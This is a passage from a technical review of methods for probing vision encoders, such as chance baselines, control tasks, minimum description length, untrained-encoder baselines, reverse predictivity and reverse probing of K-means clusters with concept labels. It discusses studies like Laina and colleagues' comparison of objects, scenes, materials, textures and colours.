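Say the object test has 20 classes and 40% of its images show a person. Always answering "person" then scores 40%, the majority baseline. The colour test has eleven equally common names, so its majority baseline is only 9%. A common correction rescales the accuracy a by the baseline b, so that 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect:

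$$s = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

| | Objects | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 60% |
| Majority baseline | 40% | 9% |
| Rescaled score | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Share of test labels that are correct | 95% | 70% |
| Rescaled score, with that share as the maximum | 0.64 | 0.84 |

The 15-point gap almost disappears. But the formula assumes that a perfect probe would score 100%, which is false if some labels are wrong. If only 70% of the colour labels are correct and the errors are unpredictable, even a probe that always names the true colour scores 70%. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with the share of correct labels reverses the ranking.

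The number of classes still affects a probe's score after rescaling for chance. Suppose a probe scores the right class above any given wrong one 97% of the time and, for simplicity, that these comparisons are independent. With eleven classes, the right class must outscore ten others, so the probe is right 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). With a hundred classes, it must outscore 99 others, so the probe is right 5% of the time. The rescaled scores are 0.71 and 0.04, although the probe separates any two classes equally well in both tests.

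Rescaling also doesn't correct for differences in the number of training images or the size of the labelled region. A texture probe trained on a hundred images per class may be far from its best performance, while an object probe trained on a thousand has levelled off. When features are averaged over the image, a wooden seat is harder to detect than the whole chair because it covers a smaller area.

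Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, generalises the formula by placing each score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a declared set of simple inputs can already predict, and the ceiling is what the best possible predictor could achieve with the full input. Garg tested this on small networks that combine the results of simulated scientific studies. When the simulated studies became noisier, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so R² fell because the data had become less informative, not because the networks' features had got worse.

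Like Garg's two datasets, two concept groups each have their own floor and ceiling. Nobody can calculate the ceiling for photographs exactly. Agreement between human labellers is a rough substitute, but setting the ceiling too low makes an encoder look better than it is.

### The shortcut through the object

A colour probe can score well without using colour at all, by recognising bananas and answering "yellow". A linear classifier is enough for this. Suppose an encoder has discarded every trace of colour but separates object classes so well that, for each class c, some weighted sum of the features, o_c(x), is about 1 for images of that class and about 0 for the rest. Then

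$$\text{yellow}(x) = \sum_{c\,\in\,\text{usually yellow}} o_c(x)$$

is also a weighted sum of the features. It is about 1 for bananas, lemons and canaries, whatever colour they have in the picture. If 90% of the objects in a dataset have their usual colour, this probe is right about 90% of the time. Material probes can do the same with chairs and wood.

A colour probe can score well by recognising objects that usually have that colour, such as bananas for yellow. Splitting the data by object class tests for this shortcut. A probe trained without bananas cannot learn to associate them with yellow, so its accuracy on them should fall towards the baseline unless it detects the colour itself. The difference in accuracy between the same probe trained on a random split and on a split by class gives an estimate of how much it relies on familiar objects.

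Holding out object classes does not fully solve the problem, because an encoder may place related classes close together. If it groups all fruit, for example, lemons in the training set can help a probe with bananas. Oneata and colleagues tested their attribute probes only on object classes absent from training, and the probes still did better on attributes concentrated in one broad category. Ye and colleagues' material classifier lost more accuracy as they held out wider groups of similar products, so the result depends on how broadly one defines a class.

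Splitting the training and test data by object class can also make an encoder look worse than it is. During training, object cues help to predict colour, so the probe gives them weight even if a cleaner colour direction exists. These weights add errors on new objects. A low score therefore means that training did not find a colour direction that works across objects, though one may still exist.

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* warns that a probe for an object's canonical colour may simply use the colour of the pixels as a shortcut. For this reason, the paper also uses greyscale pictures.

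### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their probes used vectors from ELMo, a language network that produces one for each word in a sentence, to predict the word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 options. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

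Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer did 0.1 points better on the real task but scored 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 4.5. Its tiny gain may therefore reflect the probe's power more than the features' contents. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

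The same control would work for colours. Each object class would get a random colour name, so that every banana counts as "blue" and every fire engine as "green", and a probe would be trained on a random split of the images. Its accuracy would show how well a probe can name colours purely by recognising objects, the shortcut described above. If whole classes are held out, no probe can predict their random labels, and the control accuracy falls to chance. Oneata and colleagues follow Hewitt and Liang but test on unfamiliar objects, so they can subtract the expected score of random guessing without training control probes.

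Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task hardly resembles the real one, because the best model for it only memorises labels and guesses the most frequent label for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained language network, which undermines the assumption that control accuracy depends on the probe alone. For images, an encoder that is excellent at recognising objects would therefore make random class labels easier to learn, so its selectivity for colour would fall even if it represented colour as well as other encoders do.

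### Code length and usable information

Two probes can reach the same final accuracy with very different amounts of data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this difference into a score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the features of n images, but only Alice has the labels, which she has to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no probe, sending the labels takes n log₂ K bits.

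In their online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels in this plain form. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1},\dots,x_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

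where θᵢ are the weights of the probe after it has seen the first tᵢ labels.

In an invented example, the colour labels for 1,000 images, with eleven possible colours, take 3,459 bits to encode without a probe. With encoder A, the probe learns the colours from the first 100 images and each later label takes 0.5 bits, for a total of 346 + 450 = 796 bits. With encoder B, the probe learns nothing useful until it has trained on 800 images, and then does equally well, for a total of 2,768 + 100 = 2,868 bits. Accuracy after full training would be the same for both encoders, but the probe needs far fewer images to learn colour from A.

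Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, a probe scored higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels took more bits to encode (302,000) than the real ones (173,000). Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech on the next layer up, accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

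These experiments used text, but the calculation needs only feature vectors and labels. Voita and Titov also tested a second code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. The two codes agreed on their data, but they cite earlier work in which the second compressed small image datasets much less well. The online code therefore seems the safer choice for images. Datasets with more images (n) and more classes (K) need longer codes, so to compare concept groups one would divide n log₂ K by the code length. This ratio is 4.3 for encoder A and 1.2 for encoder B. The method does not control for probes that predict an attribute by recognising the object, a shortcut that can make "yellow" very quick to learn.

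*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a related measure that makes the type of probe part of the definition. Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. Write H_V(Y) for the lowest average cross-entropy that the family can reach without seeing the features, and H_V(Y | f(X)) for the lowest it can reach with them. The usable information is

$$I_V(f(X) \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid f(X))$$

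In the earlier example of red and blue squares and circles, the best linear probe gave every image a 50% chance of being red. This leaves the full one bit of uncertainty about colour, so the features contain zero bits of colour information that a linear probe can use. They contain one usable bit for a probe family that includes one-hidden-layer networks.

This definition leads to another way of dealing with the banana problem. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what the features add for a probe that already has some baseline information B:

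$$I_V(f(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, f(X))$$

If B is the object's class, the probe receives the class as input, so the conditional measure counts only what the features add, such as whether a banana is yellow or green. Subtracting the class's score from the features' score would not measure this. If the class provides one bit about the colour and the features provide a different bit, taken from the pixels, the difference between the scores is zero, but the conditional measure is one bit. On photographs where nearly every object has its usual colour, little is left to predict once the class is known, so the conditional measure will be close to zero for any encoder.

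### Hand-made colour and texture statistics

Some labels can be computed from the pixels with simple arithmetic. The average colour of an image predicts "mostly red" fairly well, but predicts "dog" much less well. A colour probe therefore has a higher baseline than an object probe, and researchers can measure that baseline by training the same classifier on a few hand-crafted image statistics.

Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, included such a baseline in a study of 37 emeralds. A gemologist had graded the stones by their inclusions, the flaws visible inside them, placing 21 in the clearest grade, 9 in the middle one and 7 in the worst. The researchers compared four encoders that share the ViT-B/16 architecture against 14 statistics describing how saturated and bright the colours are, how uniform the texture is, and how far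 the colour histogram lies from those of reference stones. As a further control, they gave every photograph a vector of 768 random numbers.

Each probe was trained on 36 of the 37 stones and tested on the remaining one, with each stone left out in turn. This procedure was repeated for 1,000 shuffles of the labels. The p-value is the share of shuffles for which the probes did at least as well as with the real labels. The AUC values below are averages over the three grades.

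| Features | AUC, linear probe | p-value | AUC, boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with object labels | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.604 |
| SigLIP2 (captions) | 0.735 | 0.011 | 0.706 |
| MAE | 0.636 | 0.053 | 0.713 |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.079 | 0.470 |
| 14 hand-made statistics | 0.560 | 0.193 | 0.494 |
| Random vectors | 0.474 | – | 0.689 |

With a linear probe, all four encoders beat the hand-made statistics, but the two self-supervised ones do so by less than 0.08 and neither is clearly above chance. Hackett and colleagues conclude that training with labels or captions makes the grades easier to separate linearly. Decision trees score 0.689 on random vectors, which is higher than their score on the encoder trained with object labels and shows how little can be concluded from 37 images. Hackett and colleagues therefore treat the nonlinear results as secondary.

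The accuracies are even less impressive. A majority baseline that always answers with the clearest grade would be right for 21 of 37 stones (57%). The linear probe on DINOv3 was right for 43%, and the best encoder for 59%, one stone more than the baseline.

The researchers also painted dark deposits into the photographs of the 21 clear stones to check that the probes respond to inclusions and not to overall colour or shape. The SigLIP2 probe changed its grade for eight stones, the DINOv3 probe for one and the MAE probe for none. This is consistent with the self-supervised encoders ranking below SigLIP2, but the three encoders were trained on different image collections, so the training method may not be the cause of the difference.

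### Untrained encoders

An untrained encoder, with the same architecture but random weights, is a more demanding baseline than a few statistics, because random features can be rich. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a classical result to explain why.

Let ψ_ω(x) be one random feature of an image x, where ω stands for its random weights. Many quantities z(x), such as the horizontal position of an object, can be written as a weighted average over all the random features one could possibly draw:

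$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right]$$

An encoder with d random features is a sample from this collection. A linear probe can give each sampled feature ωᵢ the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, and its output is then a sample average that approaches z(x) as d grows. If no feature exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{K^2R^2}{d}$$

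So with enough random features, a linear probe can predict the factor to any desired accuracy, even though the encoder has learned nothing. The number of features needed depends on R, which is small for factors that vary smoothly with the image, in a sense that depends on the type of random feature. If K²R² is 50, the bound for 768 features is 0.07. If it is 5,000, the bound is 6.5, which is useless for a factor with a variance of 1. The result also guarantees only that good weights exist, and the probe still has to learn them from a limited number of images.

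Kutluozen and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with two hidden factors. A linear probe predicted both factors almost perfectly from about 100 random features, as it did from a trained network.

For real encoders, the benefit of training depends strongly on the concept. Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon faces with 15 adjustable properties and compared a trained DINOv3-B/16 (768 features) with an untrained copy. The untrained encoder matched the trained one on face position, face size and skin colour, with R² above 0.85. On eye colour and the geometry of the eyes and mouth, it scored at most 0.23 and usually close to zero, while the trained encoder scored between 0.67 and 0.99. Skin colour and eye colour belong to the same concept group, but skin fills much of the picture and the eyes cover only a few small spots. An average score for "colour" or a single untrained baseline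 for the whole group would hide this difference.

### Reverse predictivity

If a probe can succeed on random features, its accuracy does not show that a factor is important to the encoder. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also fit the regression in the other direction. They predict all the features f(x) from the list of known factors z(x) and calculate what share of the features' total variance this explains:

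$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

W and μ are the weights and constants that minimise the error. This measure differs from the cluster predictions of Laina and colleagues.

The forward and reverse R² can differ greatly. Suppose 12 of an encoder's 768 features are exactly the 12 factors of interest, the other 756 are unrelated to them, and all have a variance of 1. A forward probe, which predicts the factors from the features, then has an R² of 1, while the reverse R², for predicting all the features from the factors, is 12/768, or about 0.016.

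The reverse score has a ceiling, which depends on the encoder. A linear function of r independent factors can vary in at most r dimensions of the feature space. The r dimensions that hold the most variance are the first r principal components. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances along all d components, then

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}$$

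Dividing the reverse score by its ceiling, C_r, gives the fraction of that ceiling the factors reach. This makes comparisons fairer between encoders that spread their variance differently.

The main test uses computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals, with 10,000 images in each of two visual styles. The 12 factors are the horizontal position and depth of each figure. On the CLS token of DINOv3-B/16, the forward R² was 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the untrained copy. Much of this gap came from the probe's settings, because the untrained features have far less variance and the same penalty on large weights restricts them more. With a penalty tuned for each encoder, the forward scores were 0.91 for DINOv3 and 0.66 for the untrained copy. The reverse scores were 0.18 and 0.02 and hardly depended on the penalty. Forward probes therefore make the two encoders look much more alike than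 reverse predictivity does.

Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the comparison on three standard sets of computer-generated images and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They also ran both regressions on the raw pixels of all the computer-generated images, reduced to 32 × 32. The table gives the results for the CLS token of DINOv3-B/16, with a tuned penalty except on CelebA.

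| Images | Forward R²: trained | Untrained | Pixels | Share of ceiling: trained | Untrained | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with people and animals | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.07 | – | 0.28 | 0.07 | – |

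On 3D Shapes, which shows a single object in a plain room and varies colours, size and viewing angle, the trained and untrained encoders tie on the forward score, but the untrained encoder has a much higher reverse score (0.67 compared with 0.11). Kutluozen and colleagues explain that the factors that vary in this dataset account for most of the variation in the pixels, so an untrained encoder that stays close to its input scores well. On CelebA, the trained encoders they tested, including a CLIP model, reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling, while the untrained ones reached 0.07 to 0.11.

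They conclude that trained encoders fall between a random feature map and a representation whose main directions are the factors themselves. The comparison with untrained transformers supports this for the drawn scenes and CelebA. But the raw pixels of the drawn scenes score higher than DINOv3's CLS token on both forward R² and the share of the ceiling. Using both baselines shows that, for these scenes, training improves greatly on random weights but does not make position easier to read than it was in the input.

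Another of their results is harder to attribute to the pixels. They trained position probes on images in one visual style and tested them on images in the other. With features averaged over the patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.65 for the trained encoder and 0.23 for the untrained one. The scale of the predictions did not carry over, so they would need recalibrating in the new style.

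The study offers little direct evidence about materials and textures. Its main scenes test only position, and none of the drawn datasets varies what a surface is made of. The method could apply to these concepts, but the result would depend on how the researcher codes them. For example, DINOv3's reverse score on 3D Shapes was 0.56 below the untrained encoder's with hues coded as positions on a circle, but 0.08 above it with hues coded as positions on a line.

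Kutluozen and colleagues state further limits of reverse predictivity. A low reverse score shows only that the chosen factors do not dominate the features, and it can also occur when the encoder represents a factor faithfully along a curve. Reverse predictivity also gives little weight to factors that lie in directions with low variance. This matters for colour because training with colour distortion might shrink the variance along a "red" direction without removing the direction. If that direction has a hundredth of the variance of an average feature, it contributes almost nothing to the reverse score, but a forward probe can still read it by using larger weights if the noise along it is also small.

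## Predicting image clusters from concept labels

The accuracy of a forward probe does not show how much a concept matters to the way an encoder arranges images. To measure this, Laina and colleagues (ICLR 2022) clustered images by their features and tested how well labels for objects, scenes, materials and textures each predict the clusters. Their study seems to be the most direct comparison of these kinds of concept within the same encoders. The seven encoders they compared in this way date from 2019 to 2021, so they predate DINOv2 and DINOv3, and MAE is not among them.

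### Why reverse the probe?

Linear probes produce one accuracy for each concept or set of classes, but Laina and colleagues wanted a single score for the whole encoder. There is no natural way to average accuracies of 75% for a thousand object classes, 80% for wood and 60% for eleven colours, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

Separate probes can also miss combinations of attributes. An encoder might place red apples close together, away from green apples and red cars, without having a feature direction for "red" in general. A "red" probe would then do badly, even though the encoder distinguishes red apples well. One could train a probe for "red apple", but most combinations are too rare to provide enough examples. The 691 object labels and 11 colour names in the study already form 7,601 pairs.

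A reverse probe makes it unnecessary to list the combinations. It receives all the labels of an image at once and predicts where the image lies in the feature space. The squared error of such a prediction would depend on the scale of the features, since doubling every feature quadruples it. Laina and colleagues therefore sort the images into clusters and have the probe predict the cluster. (Reverse predictivity keeps the features as numbers and divides by their total variance instead.)

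### From labels to clusters

The researchers represented each ImageNet training image by its frozen features, using the 2,048 averaged features from each ResNet-50 and the 768 features of the CLS token from each vision transformer. They rescaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then ran K-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps. They set K to 1,000, so a cluster contains about 1,280 images on average. Because K-means can give different results on different runs, they made five clusterings for each encoder and averaged the main scores.

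Only the ImageNet classes came from human labellers. Nearly all the other labels came from expert models, which are networks trained with labels on other datasets. Colour names came directly from the pixels.

| Concept group | Sources of the labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Open Images (600), COCO "things" (91) | 691 |
| Scene | Places365 (365), scene attributes (102) | 467 |
| Material | COCO "stuff" (91), Materials in Context (23) | 114 |
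| Texture and colour | Describable Textures (47), colour names (11) | 58 |
| Other | presence of text (1), sentiment (3), photographic style (9) | 13 |

All these labels become yes-or-no values. If an expert outlines a patch of grass, the probe receives only the fact that the picture contains grass, without the size or position of the patch. Together with the 1,000 ImageNet classes, this gives each image x a list y of 2,343 zeros and ones. Write c for the cluster of the image. The reverse probe is

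$$q(c \mid y) = \mathrm{softmax}(Vy + a)$$

where V is a table of weights and a a list of constants. The researchers trained it on 64% of the images, used 16% for validation and tested it on the remaining 20%.

The quantity they want to estimate is the mutual information between clusters and labels:

$$I(c; y) = H(c) - H(c \mid y)$$

H(c) is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before one sees its labels. It follows from the sizes of the clusters, and for 1,000 equally large clusters it is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. H(c | y) is the uncertainty that remains once the labels are known. Nobody can calculate it directly, because it depends on the true probability of each cluster for every list of labels. But the cross-entropy of any probe is at least as large:

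$$H(c \mid y) \le \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(c \mid y)\right]$$

The two sides are equal only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(c) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe brings the bound closer to the true value. The researchers measure the cross-entropy on held-out images, so memorising training images cannot inflate the estimate.

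The scores they report for the concept groups are normalised mutual information (NMI), which they compute from the probe's predictions. If ĉ is the cluster that the probe considers most likely, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{NMI} = 100 \times \frac{2\, I(\hat{c}; c)}{H(\hat{c}) + H(c)}$$

### Two labels and four clusters

Suppose K-means divides the red and blue squares and circles from the earlier example into four equally large clusters, one for each combination of colour and shape. The uncertainty H(c) is then 2 bits. If the probe receives only the colour, two clusters remain equally likely, so the cross-entropy is 1 bit and the information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Shape alone also gives 1 bit. With both labels, no uncertainty remains, so the information is 2 bits.

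A linear reverse probe can get arbitrarily close to 2 bits. If r is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is 1 for square and −1 for circle, the probe can give each cluster the score 3(r′r + s′s), where r′ and s′ are the cluster's values of r and s. For a red square, the correct cluster scores 6, the red-circle and blue-square clusters score 0, and the blue-circle cluster scores −6. The softmax then gives the correct cluster a probability of 99.5%, so the cross-entropy is 0.007 bits. Larger weights reduce it further.

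This works even when the two red clusters lie diagonally opposite each other, as in the earlier example, where a forward colour probe performs at chance. The reverse probe predicts only the clusters' numbers, so their arrangement doesn't matter as long as K-means finds all four. Laina and colleagues describe such an encoder as having discovered "red square" without having identified "red" in isolation.

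NMI does not rise in proportion to the number of bits. Given only the colour, the probe can do no better than predict one of the two red clusters for every red image and one of the two blue clusters for every blue image. The mutual information is then 1 bit, H(ĉ) is 1 bit and H(c) is 2 bits, so NMI is 67, although the probe has half the information needed to identify the cluster and is right half the time.

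A linear reverse probe can also miss information that the concept labels carry only in combination. Suppose K-means finds two clusters, one with red squares and blue circles and the other with blue squares and red circles. An image's cluster is then the exclusive-or of its colour and shape, so changing either one alone moves the image to the other cluster, and changing both leaves it where it was. The two labels together determine the cluster, so the true mutual information between labels and cluster is 1 bit.

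A linear reverse probe cannot use this, because the images of both clusters get the same average score whatever the probe's weights are. No line separated the reds from the blues in the earlier example for the same reason. The cross-entropy is lowest when all the weights are zero. The probe then gives each cluster a probability of 50%, so the cross-entropy is 1 bit and the estimated information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

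Real images could produce something similar. For example, one cluster could contain dark objects on light backgrounds and light objects on dark ones, while another contains objects that match their backgrounds in brightness. The labels "dark object" and "dark background" would together determine the cluster, but a linear reverse probe couldn't use them to predict it. Reverse probing can therefore predict a cluster that corresponds to one combination, such as "red apple", but it can miss clusters that mix opposite combinations.

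### Gains over ImageNet labels

Laina and colleagues compared the concept groups by first training a reverse probe on the ImageNet classes alone, then adding one group of labels at a time and recording the change in NMI. The encoders include versions of MoCo, three clustering methods (SwAV, SeLa-v2 and DeepCluster-v2) and OBoW, which learns to predict the visual words in an image.

| Encoder | NMI, ImageNet labels only | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Texture and colour | Other |
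|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.70 | +2.73 | +2.92 | +2.93 | +1.04 | +0.21 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.39 | +2.43 | +2.09 | +2.03 | +0.43 | −0.24 |
| SwAV | 61.94 | +2.42 | +1.92 | +2.01 | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.29 | +2.23 | +1.69 | +1.69 | +0.03 | −0.45 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.29 | +2.17 | +1.54 | +1.70 | +0.12 | −0.35 |
| OBoW | 64.73 | +2.77 | +1.82 | +2.13 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.69 | +1.51 | +0.32 | +0.21 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

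Laina and colleagues conclude that these encoders use about as much information about scenes and materials as about objects, and sometimes more. They add that better encoders rely less on low-level concepts such as texture. In their view, MoCo-v3's clusters have very little in common with any concepts except the ImageNet classes, although it was trained without those labels.

They also trained probes without the ImageNet labels. For MoCo-v1, the object labels from Open Images and COCO predicted the clusters about as well as the ImageNet classes did. Those labels are coarser, with one label for all dogs where ImageNet has many breeds, so MoCo-v1's clusters probably don't separate categories as fine as dog breeds.

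Pairs of similar clusters show what the extra labels add. Two of MoCo-v2's clusters consist of French horns, and the ImageNet label cannot distinguish them. Object labels show that they differ in whether a person is in the picture. Scene labels separate volcanoes from mountains with creeks, and material labels help identify a cluster of shipwrecks. Texture labels separate cut fruit from whole fruit, and peacocks with open tails from peacocks with closed ones. These examples are not typical, because the researchers chose them for how much the labels helped. The researchers also note that the clusters for which texture helps are usually of lower quality.

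### Is there a trend towards objects?

For materials and scenes, the apparent decline down the table comes from one unusual encoder, MoCo-v3, once we allow for how much ImageNet labels already predict. When they predict most of an encoder's clusters, less remains for other labels to explain. Dividing each gain by the distance between the ImageNet score and 100 roughly corrects for this. Materials then account for 4.6% to 6.0% of the remaining distance in every encoder except MoCo-v3, where they account for less than 1%. Their share is highest in OBoW, the second-best encoder in the table. Scenes account for 4.3% to 5.6%, except in MoCo-v3, where they account for 1%.

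Texture and colour do decline after this correction, from 2.0% for MoCo-v1 to 1.0% for MoCo-v2 and at most 0.6% for the others. The correction is crude, since no realistic set of labels would bring NMI to 100, but it supports the researchers' conclusion about texture more than their conclusion about materials.

MoCo-v3's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. With all the concept groups at once, the ResNet-50 version reaches an NMI of 71.45, 3.76 above its score with ImageNet labels. Yet the gains from adding each of the five groups separately sum to only 1.30. For MoCo-v1, the gain is 8.24 with all the groups together and the separate gains sum to 9.83, as one would expect if the groups partly duplicate each other. Perhaps combining labels matters unusually much for MoCo-v3, or perhaps the two experiments used different settings.

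The negative gains indicate how large the errors might be. Extra labels cannot reduce the true mutual information, because a probe could give them zero weight. A change of −0.36 must therefore come from imperfect training, chance differences between training and test images, or reducing the probe's probabilities to a single predicted cluster. If such effects can lower a score by 0.36, MoCo-v3's gains of 0.32 for scenes and 0.21 for materials are too small to interpret, though its gain of 1.51 for objects is more convincing.

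### Do the groups measure different things?

The gains for scenes and materials are almost the same in every encoder, differing by at most 0.31. This may be because both groups largely describe the background. Most material labels are COCO's "stuff" classes, and a scene label such as "ski slope" already implies snow and sky. Laina and colleagues interpret the two gains together as evidence that the encoders rely on context.

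*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that backgrounds influence the clusters. The test images came from ImageNet-9, a set with nine broad classes, and had their objects pasted onto other backgrounds. The clusters were scored by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is similar to NMI but subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For a MoCo-v3 ResNet-50, AMI was 60 when the new background came from an image of the same class and 48 when it came from a random image. AMI also fell for encoders trained with labels, from 71 to 60 for a ResNet-50. The results support a role for context but not for materials in particular.

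Material labels can also stand in for objects. "Skin" is a material, and Laina and colleagues found that material labels help to distinguish clusters with and without hands. The object group contains "person", "human hand" and "human face", so the same people can produce a gain for both groups. Because the researchers added each group separately, such information is counted twice in the table. Adding materials after both objects and scenes would be a stricter test of whether the clusters depend on materials. Their cumulative comparison does add the groups in sequence, but the order is fixed, so any information that two groups share is credited to the one added first.

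### How ImageNet labels hide materials and colours

All the gains measure what a concept group adds once the ImageNet class is known. This favours concepts that vary within a class, and many materials hardly do. Suppose an encoder's only clusters are two of equal size, one for wooden things and one for metal things. If every class has a usual material and 99% of its images show it, the ImageNet labels alone provide 0.92 of the 1 bit needed to identify an image's cluster. Adding perfect material labels gains only 0.08 bits, although material is the only thing the clusters represent. If 90% of the images show the usual material, the gain is 0.47 bits.

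People, by contrast, appear with some French horns and not with others, so the ImageNet label doesn't determine whether "person" applies. This difference could explain part of the object labels' lead. Laina and colleagues measured the overlap in the other direction and found that a linear model can predict the ImageNet class from all the other labels for 46.8% of images. Accuracy was much lower without the object labels, so the remaining groups contain much information that the ImageNet classes don't.

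The groups also differ in number of labels, and the 691 object labels can describe an image in far more detail than the 58 for texture and colour. Identifying an image's exact cluster takes about 10 bits. Each image gets exactly one of the 47 textures, so its texture label can supply at most log₂ 47 bits, or about 5.5, a limit that *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) also derives for this dataset. This limit alone cannot explain gains as small as 0.03, though, and materials match or exceed objects for MoCo-v1 with only a sixth as many labels.

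Poor labels may be a more serious problem for texture. The texture expert was trained on close-ups but had to assign one texture to every ImageNet picture, even one of a plain grey car. Even moderate errors remove much of the information. If two equally large clusters differ only in whether the object is striped, perfect labels provide 1 bit of information about the cluster, but labels that are wrong at random for 20% of the images provide only 0.28 bits. The clusters could therefore depend quite strongly on texture even if the gain for texture is weak.

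The study pools the 11 colour names with the 47 textures, so it has no separate result for colour. The colour labels come from the pixels and should be more reliable than the texture labels, so the small combined gain is some evidence that colour explains little about these clusters beyond what the ImageNet class already explains. One possible reason is that training randomly changes the images' colours.

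### What K-means leaves out

K-means minimises the squared distance between images and their cluster centres, so it divides the images along directions in which the features vary most. *Solving clustering as ill-posed problem* (2022) cites a proof by Ding and He that the first K − 1 principal components solve a relaxed version of the K-means problem, in which cluster membership can take continuous values.

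Colour labels can fail to predict the clusters even when the encoder represents colour. Suppose an encoder has two features. One is 3 for animals and −3 for vehicles, and the other is 1 for red things and −1 for blue things, with all four combinations equally common. With K = 2, separating animals from vehicles leaves an average squared distance of 1 to the cluster centre, while separating red from blue leaves 9. K-means therefore separates animals from vehicles, and the colour labels provide 0 bits about the clusters. A forward probe on the same features would still predict colour perfectly. With K = 4, each combination gets its own cluster and colour provides 1 bit.

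Rescaling every feature to the same standard deviation, as Laina and colleagues do, would equalise these two features but would not remove the problem in general. An encoder can use 200 features to separate animals from vehicles and only 2 to separate red from blue. If each feature is 1 or −1, splitting by object type reduces the squared distance by 200, while splitting by colour reduces it by 2.

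This makes the choice of K = 1,000 important, because ImageNet also has 1,000 classes. If an encoder separates the classes very well, K-means may form one cluster for each class and have none left to separate red chairs from blue ones. The gain from colour would then be zero, however clearly the features encode it. Better encoders could have smaller gains for this reason alone, without having discarded any information about texture or colour. Repeating the comparison with several thousand clusters would show whether the gains return.

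### Checks on the method

Laina and colleagues varied K from 500 to 3,000, but only with all the concept groups together. The estimated mutual information rose steadily with K, as expected, since finer clusters preserve more of the features. The ranking of the encoders stayed mostly the same from K = 1,000 upwards. The exceptions included BYOL, which reached the level of the best encoders at large K, and PCL-v2, which fell behind. The check supports the overall ranking but does not cover the gains for individual groups.

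Keeping K fixed within a comparison also matters, because NMI tends to rise with the number of clusters. For SeLa-v1, NMI was 59.9 with 1,000 clusters and 64.7 with 3,000, while AMI fell from 49.0 to 37.4. Lowe and colleagues prefer AMI because it corrects for chance agreement.

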